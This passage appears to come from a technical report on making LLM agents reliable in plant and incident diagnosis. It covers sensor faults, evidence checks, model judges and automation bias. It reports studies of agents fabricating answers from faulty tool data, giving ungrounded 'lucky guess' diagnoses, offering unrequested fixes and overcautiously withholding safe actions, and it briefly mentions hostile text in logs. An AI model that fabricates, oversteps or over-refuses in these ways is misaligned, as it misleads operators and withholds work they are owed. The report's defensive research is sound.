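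Agents may also fail to search. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested four models on faults in industrial equipment, with lessons from earlier incidents available in a searchable journal. The agents called the search tool in only 4 of 80 trials, and removing the relevant journal entries changed the average score by less than 0.01. The models did use the same lessons when the researchers put them in the prompt.

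### Measured harm

Added knowledge can turn correct answers into wrong ones even when it improves the average. On OpenRCA's bank, Gopal and Krishnan found that the manual rules corrected 22 wrong diagnoses but led GPT-5.2 to get 10 wrong of the 38 it had got right without them. On CB2, the mined rules corrected 19 diagnoses and made two wrong. Some of these changes may be random, but when they reran one version on CB2, only one of the 78 results changed.

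Damarla and Zhu added a few similar questions with correct answers to Qwen2.5-7B's prompt. The model corrected 46 wrong answers but also got 51 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the examples. The net loss of five is small enough to be chance, but the 51 new errors replaced about one in six of the answers that had been right.

Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to follow its instructions. *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) told models to explain faults in chip designs without writing code. Without retrieval, nearly all of their answers complied. Adding retrieval improved the diagnoses, but every model offered unrequested solutions much more often. In a plant, an assistant that is supposed only to explain an alarm could similarly start recommending repairs.

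## What happens when the data are stale, missing or false?

Evidence packets, typed queries and retrieved manuals all rely on the plant's readings without checking them. If a reading is false, a model that repeats it accurately will mislead the operator.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested the effect of false readings on software that tracks electricity demand in Germany. The software estimates demand, adjusts generation, and passes its figures to a language model, which explains each adjustment in one sentence. For ten hourly steps, the researchers added 600 MW to every demand reading, and the software's estimate drifted until it was 490 MW too high. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model wrote 30 explanations during those steps, and none flagged a problem. In the last step, true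 demand was 52,180 MW and the false reading was 52,780 MW. GPT-4o cited the false figure and described the adjustment as "a routine response" to rising demand.

That sentence was faithful to the prompt, so a check against the record would have passed it. The test was hard, though, because the error was only about 1.5 times the software's usual error, and the models received one step at a time and were prompted to focus on practical implications rather than the math. Raval and colleagues did not test whether a simple statistical detector would have caught the error.

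### How readings go wrong

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) lists eight sensor faults that engineers can simulate in tests: wrong gain, constant offset, a stuck value, delay, noise, lost packets, drift and spikes. Other faults arise after the reading has left the sensor. Here is how some of them might affect tank T1:

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The level transmitter reads 1 cm higher each month | A second level sensor or a calibration |
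| Stuck sensor | The transmitter sends the same level for hours while the pump runs | Comparison with the flow meters |
| Late data | At 14:40, the latest row is still from 14:02 | An age limit |
| Missing data | There are no rows from 14:20 to 14:30, when the level peaked | A gap check |
| Unit mismatch | A meter sends 2.2 liters a second, and the software stores 2.2 cubic meters an hour | Comparison with the change in level |
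| Clock mismatch | The pump's clock is ten minutes fast, so the level seems to rise before the pump starts | Comparison of both clocks with a common source |
| Duplicate source | One transmitter's readings arrive by two routes and look like two sensors that agree | A record of where each reading came from |
| Wrong link | The database lists T7's transmitter as T1's | Running T1's pump to see which reading moves |
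| Tampering | An intruder replaces the readings with plausible ones | A meter that the intruder cannot reach |

Many plants estimate a product's quality with a soft sensor, a program that infers it from other measurements. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) explains that these estimates can drift after a sensor fault, maintenance or a change of raw material. Laboratory tests and retraining may take hours or days, and the biased estimates can affect alarms in the meantime.

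Wearables lose readings in ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable Agentic Data Science* (2026) lists causes such as lost wireless packets, paused apps and periods when nobody is wearing the device. *LSM-2* (2025), which draws on 1.6 million day-long recordings, describes missing data as ubiquitous. To reflect such problems, Kodathala and colleagues included duplicate and stale records in AskWearables' simulated data.

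### Checks before the model runs

Ordinary code can test a reading before it reaches the prompt. A range check would reject a level of 1,843 cm in a two-meter tank, and a rate check would reject a jump that the pump could not have caused. Many industrial devices also attach a quality flag, such as "good" or "bad", which the software should pass on with the value. However, a stuck transmitter may still send "good" if its electronics are working.

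An age limit should depend on how fast the system can change. Suppose T1's latest reading is 184.3 cm, which is 5.7 cm below its alarm, and the pump can move the level by at most 0.075 cm a second, as in Klymenko's simulated tank:

5.7 / 0.075 = 76 seconds

Once this reading is more than 76 seconds old, the water may already have reached the alarm level. Code should enforce this 76-second limit, because models are poor at judging how old data are. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that even when agents received explicit times, their decisions about when to check again did not match people's preferences.

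No single check is enough. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the test conditions that language models had extracted for another program. Unit and physics checks caught errors of scale and other checks caught other kinds, but none of them caught every error.

Ghorbani and colleagues let the model diagnose a problem only after the data pass three gates. The first gate tests the connections and the data format. The second requires complete key fields, timestamps accurate to within five seconds and, according to the paper's summary table, no gaps longer than 60 seconds. The third checks that the prompt contains the required sections and exact alert numbers. If a gate fails, the system gives only a limited summary.

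Their 2026 trial used ten simulated devices and 142,403 samples. Every key field was complete, no percentage exceeded 100, and the longest gap was about 36 seconds. These figures do not measure the accuracy of the model's answers. The researchers also introduced missing packets and timing errors, but do not report how many the gates caught.

The trial also shows how a gap check can mislead. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at a ten-day period, but they report about 14,200 samples per device on "the day with data". Ten devices would produce 142,000 samples at that rate, so nearly all the data seem to come from one day. The gap check did not reveal this because it measures the time between readings that arrived. If a device stops sending for good, no later reading marks the end of the gap, so the software also needs an age limit.

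Ghorbani and colleagues give one comparison of the model's answers when a sensor was disconnected. Without the second and third gates, the model attributed a shutdown to overheating from high processor use, but with them it answered, "Insufficient fresh telemetry available." IBM's "Not Enough Data" label serves the same purpose.

### A tank that should be filling

Range, rate and age checks test one instrument at a time. A mass balance compares several instruments, using the fact that water flowing into a tank must flow out or raise the level.

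Suppose T1 has a floor area of 4 square meters. Its meters show 10 cubic meters of water an hour flowing in and 8 flowing out. The level should therefore rise by

(inflow − outflow) / area = (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5 meters an hour

After half an hour, the water should be 25 cm higher, but the transmitter has sent 150 cm the whole time. Each reading is recent and plausible on its own, but the level readings are inconsistent with the flow readings. A model that receives only the level will report that T1 is steady at 150 cm.

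The balance reveals the conflict but not its cause. Any of these faults would produce the same three readings:

- The level transmitter is stuck, and the water is really at 175 cm.
- The inflow meter reads 2 cubic meters an hour too high.
- The outflow meter reads 2 cubic meters an hour too low.
- T1 is leaking 2 cubic meters an hour.

PRO-AID had several equations to compare, but T1 has only one, so the operator needs new evidence. If it is safe, the operator could close the inlet valve for a few minutes. With 8 cubic meters an hour flowing out, the level should fall by 2 meters an hour, or 3.3 cm a minute. If the reading stays flat, the transmitter is stuck. If it falls by 3.3 cm a minute, the transmitter and outflow meter readings agree, so the inflow meter is probably wrong. If it falls by 4.2 cm a minute, water is leaving at 10 cubic meters an hour, so either there is a leak or the outflow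 meter is faulty.

The balance also misses small errors. If each flow meter can be off by 2%, the expected change in level is uncertain by up to 9 cm an hour, which is far too much to reveal a transmitter that drifts by 1 cm a month. Two flow meters that both read 2 cubic meters an hour too high would also pass, because the errors cancel.

### What provenance adds

A record of where data came from lets an engineer trace a suspicious answer back to an instrument. Shyalika and colleagues argue that every maintenance answer should state the period it covers and cite the sensors, events and maintenance records it is based on. Their system summarizes each sensor's readings over a fixed period and stores the source file and times with the summary. Ordinary code then checks the citations in the model's answer against these stored records.

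Ten experts used 22 question-and-answer pairs to compare the system with a language model working alone. They found severe overclaims in 2% of the system's answers and 28% of those from the model alone. That difference reflects the whole system, which also includes a knowledge graph and a program that estimates risk.

Shyalika and colleagues also removed only the provenance rules. With GPT-4o-mini, a combined score for format, citations and diagnosis then fell from 0.89 to 0.19. A drop this large is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that a simpler version, also without those rules, averaged about 0.62 on the same three measures.

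These tests assumed the records were correct, so they did not cover faulty instruments. Provenance would still help, because engineers who found a faulty instrument could look up every answer that had relied on it.

### Do models notice bad data?

Models are more likely to admit failure when a tool reports an error than when it returns plausible but faulty data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents faulty files, databases and web services in 2,100 runs. When the system denied access, the agents reported failure in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned data that looked plausible but were incomplete or altered, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs.

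One agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as a fabrication, but the agent had correctly added up the rows it received. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models, gave false answers in 5.5% of all runs and in 27.2% of runs with this type of fault.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps models handle bad data. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rates were 8.3 percentage points higher when agents did not write out their reasoning. However, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found in 1,920 trials that reasoning models noticed faults less often than similar models without reasoning training.

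Missing images can go unnoticed too. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual questions, and most of the leading models it tested still answered confidently 90–100% of the time. A robot could therefore report a pressure even if its photograph of the gauge failed to upload. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that black camera images hardly lowered many models' scores on driving questions. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) found that several models' steering and speed decisions barely depended on the image. In its tests, always choosing "slow" scored better than a program that used the scene's geometry, so a good driving score does not prove that a model is using its camera.

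When data are sparse, models tend to give explanations that the data don't support. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' phone and wearable records. The models often described the change correctly, then attributed it to stress or fatigue without enough evidence. Giving them more data did not reliably help. Telling them to stay within the data and mention gaps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

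Having a model fill gaps in the data is also unsafe. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026), models estimated missing values less well in private or specialized datasets, and most plant records are both.

Even correct readings may have little influence on a model. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), accurate sensor data presented as numbers had almost no effect on the models' decisions when users' statements contradicted the data.

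### Warning the model or withholding the value

If a check fails, the software can pass on the suspect value with a warning or withhold it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares these options for databases that return a wrong count without an error message. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research databases, including counts up to 691 times too large.

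Their main check works like a mass balance. Suppose T1 had 40 alarms last year, 12 of them in January. The January alarms and the rest must add up to the total:

12 + 28 = 40

If the database ignores the month, it returns 40 for January and 40 for the other months. The sum is then 80 instead of 40, so the software can detect that something is wrong.

Seven open models answered questions from a test database with faults of this kind:

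| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The false count | 74.0% |
| The false count and a warning | 70.1% |
| The same, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| No count, because the software withheld it | 1.7% |

In one test, the warnings lowered the models' average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but the models usually reported the count anyway. Permission to decline helped some models far more than others, with error rates ranging from 0% to 59%. Newer models also needed the safeguard, as three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without it and 0.5% of the time with it.

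The safeguard did not reduce accuracy when the database worked properly. When there was a fault, the agents mostly said they could not determine the count, so an operator would still have to find it another way. The safeguard was also weaker against types of fault it was not designed for, where it cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. It would not have caught the chiller query that left out 2019, because the software would have had no year to test.

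### Checking an independent meter

A second source helps only if it does not share the first one's fault. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local power grid with 26 solar installations. An agent had to decide whether some of them could supply more power without pushing the voltage above its limit. In some cases, an attacker had falsified the readings from the solar equipment.

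When an attacker falsified the readings, a conventional safety check that relied on them approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Requesting the readings again barely helped, because the attacker could send the same false values. Checking up to four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control, cut unsafe approvals to about 3%. This stricter check also rejected about a fifth of the safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the voltage limit. Attacks designed to defeat the stricter check got 20% of unsafe requests through.

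The independent readings worked best when the software let them override the suspect ones. In a comparison, the software approved 32% of unsafe requests when it blended all the readings into one estimate, and 8% when it tested the request directly against the independent meters. Both methods were set to reject safe requests equally often.

In November 2026, Xia let Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 make the decisions. The models could read the independent meters, and each result was labeled with its source. Checking the meters was optional, but they did so in 89–100% of cases, and none of the 174 unsafe requests made with falsified readings led to a violation. However, the models were so cautious that they released only 68–76% of the power they could have released safely.

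This is much better than the 0 in 30 that Raval and colleagues reported. The Claude models were newer and also had a second source to consult, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. Hostile text in logs or notes can also influence a model, so software should treat such text as data and never let it switch off a check.

Wrong links between equipment and records were harder to catch. When the records assigned a solar unit to the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the Claude models caused violations in 5 of 69 unsafe requests. Reading the independent meters was not enough to catch the error, because they carried the same wrong labels. Xia's full check therefore also makes part of the requested change and tests whether the meters respond as predicted, much as an operator might close T1's inlet valve as a test. With wrong phase labels, the full check still approved 12% of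 unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the conventional check.

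## Can software check whether an answer rests on the evidence?

Even with accurate readings, an agent can name the right cause without checking the evidence for it. Suppose a stuck valve causes nine in ten of tank T1's high levels. An agent that always answers "stuck valve" without checking the valve will be right 90% of the time, and would score well on a test that grades only the final answer. If the plant later fits better valves, so that a faulty transmitter causes most high levels, the same agent will usually be wrong.

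An ungrounded diagnosis is a correct answer that the agent's evidence does not support. In a benchmark, researchers know the cause and can list the evidence that would establish it. Nobody has that list in a working plant, so software has to check the individual claims in a report.

### The right service without a path

The original OpenRCA records only the cause of each failure. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) provides 500 failures that are also labelled with the path from the fault to the symptom. The researchers injected the faults deliberately, so they could work forward from a known cause. If they slowed a database, for example, they could check that calls to it slowed down and then that payments timed out.

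The 11 models they tested found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. The diagnosis was ungrounded in the other 14.5% of cases, about one in five of the answers that named a correct service. Naming at least one correct service is a lenient measure, since an agent that lists several suspects is more likely to include a right one.

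Benchmarks can also give agents credit for work they did not do. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) warns about systems with a fallback rule that names a cause when the agent reaches no verdict. If the rule happens to be right, ordinary scoring credits the answer to the agent's reasoning.

### Stopping at the first telling log line

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored each agent's investigation as well as its answer. The researchers created 754 faults of 57 types in an online shop and a train-ticket system, both running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. They saved the output of 12 diagnostic tools for each incident so that agents could choose their own queries but would all draw on the same data.

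For each case, they listed the facts that an investigator should establish, three on average. In one case, the shop's currency service had no pods to send requests to, because it was looking for a label that its pods lacked. The relevant facts were:

- A: The service has no pods available.
- B: The service looks for pods labeled "production".
- C: Its pods do not have that label.
- D: A configuration file shows both B and C.

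The evidence is complete if the agent establishes

A and [D or (B and C)]

An agent that finds only A and B gets full credit for the first part and half for the second, so its coverage is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Its evidence is still incomplete, because it never compared the label with the pods.

The results for the shop show how differently two models can fail:

| Result | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
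| Right diagnosis, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Right diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked complete evidence. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, more often collected all the evidence it needed and then drew the wrong conclusion, so a score for evidence cannot replace a score for the answer.

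The researchers manually examined 100 correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence, from GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling log line or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several faults. The agent had reached the answer by a valid route absent from the benchmark in only five cases, so gaps in the answer key explain little of the result.

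In one of the ticket system's failures, a login service was trying to reach a database on port 34001. The agent saw that the database refused the connection and correctly concluded that the port was wrong. But it never looked up the right port, 3306, which an engineer would need for the repair. In another case, an agent blamed a delay in the shop's code but never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause.

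The test may have encouraged this. Agents received a list of possible fault types and only had to name a component and a type, so a log line was often enough to pick the right answer. An agent that has to explain a repair might investigate further.

The software around the model also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a standard agent and in Codex, a coding agent. On the shop, cases with complete evidence rose from 68% with the standard agent to 83% with Codex, and correct diagnoses rose from 81% to 86%. On the ticket system, complete evidence rose from 38% to 81% and correct diagnoses from 55% to 67%. Codex used 2.3 times as many tokens as the standard agent on the shop and 1.6 times as many on the ticket system.

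### Lucky guesses from error messages

The same problem occurs in the pipelines that turn a company's records into figures. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, released in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, describe a dashboard that shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. The cause is a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. To trace the error, an agent should inspect that table, the payments converted with it, and the revenue table built from those payments. The benchmark measures

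evidence recall = items inspected on the path / all items on the path

An agent that inspects one of the three tables has a recall of 1/3. If it still names the right cause, the benchmark counts the answer as a lucky guess, because the recall is below 1/2.

Seven models made 128 attempts each. They were right 48% of the time on average, and 18% of their correct answers were lucky guesses. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 68.8% of attempts, and 14.8% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right in only 19.5% of attempts, but a similar share of its correct answers, 16.0%, were lucky guesses.

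Error messages made guessing easier. Of the 326 correct diagnoses of failures that produced an explicit error, 75 were lucky guesses, compared with none of the 105 correct diagnoses of silent errors, such as the wrong revenue figure. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed every renamed column, but 92% of these answers were lucky guesses because the error message included the column's name.

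Training can reduce guessing. Kwok and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt each task several times and rewarded correct answers that rested on more of the evidence. On about 500 test attempts, the share of its correct diagnoses that were grounded in the evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Training the model only to imitate good investigations cut its accuracy to 17.1%, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

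The rates in these benchmarks are not directly comparable. DataTrace requires half of the evidence, while Cloud-OpsBench requires a complete set, which helps explain why GPT-5 did so badly on Cloud-OpsBench. DataTrace also recognizes only one path per task, and in 7 of its 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. Opening a table also does not prove that the agent used what it found.

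### One sentence, seven claims

During normal use, software has no list of required evidence, but it can break a report into claims and test each one. Suppose an assistant writes, "T1 peaked at 188.8 cm at 14:25, 1.2 cm below its alarm, because the inlet valve stuck open, as work order 5512 records." Ordinary code could check it like this:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The highest level was 188.8 cm | Find the maximum in T1's readings | Correct |
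| T1 reached it at 14:25 | Read the time stored with that level | Correct |
| The margin was 1.2 cm | Compute 190 − 188.8 | Correct |
| Work order 5512 exists | Look up the number | Correct |
| It records a stuck valve on T1 | Read the order's machine and fault fields | Wrong: the order is for T7 |
| T1's valve stuck open | Apply a rule: still open a minute after a command to close | Correct |
| The valve caused the rise | Compare the times of the two events | Wrong: the rise began first |

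In this example, the controller sent the valve a command to close at 14:20, and the valve was still open at 14:22. But the level was already rising by 14:10, so something else must have started the rise. The explanation in the sentence is wrong even though every number in it is right.

Code can reject a causal claim whose timing, direction or size does not fit the record, but it usually cannot prove one. If the valve had stuck at 14:05, the timing would fit, but a failing outlet pump might still be the real cause. If the transmitter is wrong, all the calculations will match a false reading.

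A language model may be needed to split a sentence into claims, but it does not have to decide whether they are true. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes this division of work for clinical trial reports. Python code recalculates counts, percentages and statistics, while the language model finds relevant passages and suggests items for review. IBM's rule-based verifier would not detect the wrong work order because it checks only a report's overall label.

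### The right number from the wrong place

The work order shows why software should check more than whether a record exists. Numbers also need more than an existence check. If a prompt contains readings from T1 and T7, a rule that accepts any figure in the prompt would let a model report T7's level as T1's.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured this problem in research papers written by AI agents. They compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' files. About four in five unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

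Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the labels on the matching result. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. In one paper, an agent reported a score of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The closest match was a setting rather than a result, so the checker did not certify the score. Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) came from the right source.

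*Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a stricter design for financial reports, in which each number must cite the calculation that produced it. A matching value from another calculation does not count. The equivalent for T1 would be to cite the sensor and time of each reading. This design does not guarantee that every unit or interpretation is right.

The closest test on telemetry comes from mobile networks. Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026), in *C-RE-ACT*, deliberately delayed or dropped traffic in 280 experiments. Conventional software ranked the abnormal metrics and built a graph of how they influenced each other, and an agent wrote a report on each incident. A script with no language model then compared the reports with the ranking and the graph:

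| Claim in the reports | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Quoted ranks and scores | 565 of 565 |
| Names of metrics | 645 of 650 |
| Metrics directly connected to the failure | 534 of 616 |
| Affected connections between components | 262 of 280 reports |
| Affected components | 209 of 280 reports |

Only 178 reports (64%) passed every check. The agent copied numbers perfectly but was less reliable about relationships. Most of its errors about components began with another tool, a language model that answered questions about the graph. In 56 of the 62 reports that omitted an affected component, this tool had given a wrong answer about it. The checks test agreement with the graph, so they would not detect a mistake in the graph itself.

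### Keeping rival explanations open

Separate checks on each claim do not reveal whether another explanation fits better. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built a system that records several possible causes and breaks each into claims. Specialist agents investigate the claims and return one of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient. The system ranks the causes by

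score = support − contradiction

Suppose each supported claim adds one point to an explanation's score, each contradicted claim subtracts one, and a claim with insufficient evidence adds nothing. For T1, if the evidence supports the claim that the valve stuck open but contradicts the claims that inflow was above normal and that the rise began after the valve stuck, the valve explanation scores 1 − 2 = −1. If the evidence supports two claims about a failing outlet pump and is insufficient for a third, the pump explanation scores 2. These scores rank the explanations but are not probabilities.

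JustDiag can end an investigation as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. When an investigation stalls, the report still gives the leading explanation, the competing explanations, the conflicts between them, and the next check to make.

Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a large data center. Gemini 3 Flash made the diagnoses, and GPT-5.4 scored them against accounts written by engineers. Compared with a similar system that did not track rival claims, JustDiag raised the score for the final answer from 51.0 to 57.7 and the score for the investigation from 44.0 to 50.5, but took 45% longer and used 42% more tokens. The final-answer score is the more useful comparison because the investigation score rewards a clear record of evidence and alternatives, which JustDiag was designed to produce.

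The simpler system completed 65 of the 66 investigations and JustDiag completed 62. In one of the three JustDiag investigations that stalled, a server had a surge of connections, a heavy load and slow storage. The simpler system identified the disks as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag's leading explanation was an overloaded application, but it kept storage and memory problems as alternatives and recommended a check to distinguish them.

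A trial on ten incidents suggests which parts of the system matter, but it is too small to be conclusive. Removing the links from findings to evidence lowered the investigation score from 53.8 to 35.4, but the answer score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. Without those links, the system could still write a plausible diagnosis, but an engineer would struggle to check it. Removing the competition between explanations raised the answer score slightly, to 55.8.

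### When the checker is a language model

Code cannot easily test every claim, so many systems use a language model as a judge. This can work well if the judge looks up the evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) planted faults in records of agents' work and paired each faulty record with a clean one. A verifier that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and queried these records detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions, a gap of 95 percentage points. Two other verifiers with access to the records reached gaps of 67 and 71 points, and some verifiers stayed below 10. Planted faults may be easier to find than an agent's own mistakes.

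A judge can also share the error it should detect. If the assistant miscounts T1's readings and puts the peak at 14:30, a similar model may make the same mistake and approve the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice tests, judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

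Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine models were correlated. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make such decisions.

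The choice of judge can also change the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the integrity of 30 research submissions that GPT-6 Astra had already graded. Claude passed twice as many, though the two judges also ran in different software. When Claude checked individual numbers, it recognized more of the valid ones than the strict checker did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. JustDiag's scores depend on a single model judge, so its gains are less certain than gains measured by counting correct diagnoses would be.

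Checks that fail in different ways are more useful together. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared code that looked up reference values with a method that asked a model the same question eight times and flagged disagreement. For one chemical property, formation energy, the code found 31% of the errors and the repeated questions found 67%. But only 36% of the claims the second method flagged were wrong.

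### True findings that fail the checks

A strict check also rejects true statements. The checker that was right on 92% of the numbers it certified could certify only 23% of all numbers. People traced 57% of the uncertified ones to the right source in one sample and 72% in another. In a report with 12 numbers, it would certify about three, and five to seven of the other nine would probably be valid, so deleting everything uncertified would remove more valid numbers than invalid ones.

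The network reports show the same problem. Of the 280 reports, 102 failed at least one check, but only 11 of the 280 gave the wrong location for the trouble. Blocking every report that failed a check would therefore have withheld at least 91 that gave the engineer the right location.

Software can avoid much of this loss by treating a contradiction differently from a missing match. It should block the claim that work order 5512 concerns T1, because the order is for T7. If it cannot find a source for a number, it can show the number to the operator, marked as unconfirmed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending such claims to a person for review.

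## Can people be relied on to catch the errors?

When software can neither confirm nor reject a claim, a person usually has to decide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Approving and verifying

Suppose T1's level transmitter is again stuck at 150 cm while the tank fills. The assistant writes, "T1 is steady at 150 cm. No action needed," above a button marked "Approve". An operator who presses the button because the report seems plausible has approved it without verifying it. Opening the level record first helps only slightly, because the record also shows 150 cm. To verify the report, the operator has to check it against something that could prove it wrong, such as the flow meters or a look into the tank.

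To catch the error, the operator needs access to the flow readings as well as the summary, and enough time to compare them. They must also know the tank well enough to work out that the level should be rising by 50 cm an hour. Once they find the conflict, they need the authority to reject the report, even if that delays other work.

Forming an opinion before reading the model's also helps. An operator who checks the flow meters first will expect a rise and find a flat line strange, while one who has just read the model's "steady" may take the flat line as confirmation. The software logs one click either way, so nobody can tell from the log which approvals involved any checking.

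### What automation bias does to experts

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and check less. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) gathers evidence of it from several fields and distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The operator who approves "T1 is steady" makes an error of omission. The operator would make an error of commission if the assistant then recommended closing T1's outlet and the operator did so while the flow meters showed the tank filling.

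The earliest evidence comes from aviation simulator studies in the 1990s, in which pilots followed wrong automated recommendations even when other evidence contradicted them. Some shut down an engine because of a false alert, though they had said earlier that they would not. Stein also describes two incidents in the 2003 Iraq War in which operators of Patriot missile systems fired on friendly aircraft that the software had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis blamed training that had put too little emphasis on checking the software's classifications.

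Medicine has the most measurements. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after 6–11% of their consultations with decision-support software. In a large US study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If each correct piece of advice raised accuracy and each wrong one lowered it by those amounts, the advice would have to be right in more than 72–80% of cases to help on average.

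Experience helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

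| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The nuclear evidence is much thinner. Stein's abstract lists nuclear work among the sources of evidence, but Stein acknowledges in the paper that direct evidence is limited because nuclear regulators have only begun to use AI in their reviews, so the argument is a prediction. Reviewers of a reactor's safety case have months rather than seconds, and several people examine the same documents, which should help them catch errors. But over those months they may get used to a tool that is usually right, lose practice at doing the work themselves, or assume that a colleague has checked.

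### Professionals reviewing wrong answers

The most direct recent measurement of how people respond to errors in a language model's output is in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarize the study. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission.

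Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error. They sent 35–45% of the faulty replies unedited. Some edited a faulty reply but left the error in, so an edit does not prove that the reviewer noticed it. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

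Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given altered recommendations scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of these physicians may never have seen the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

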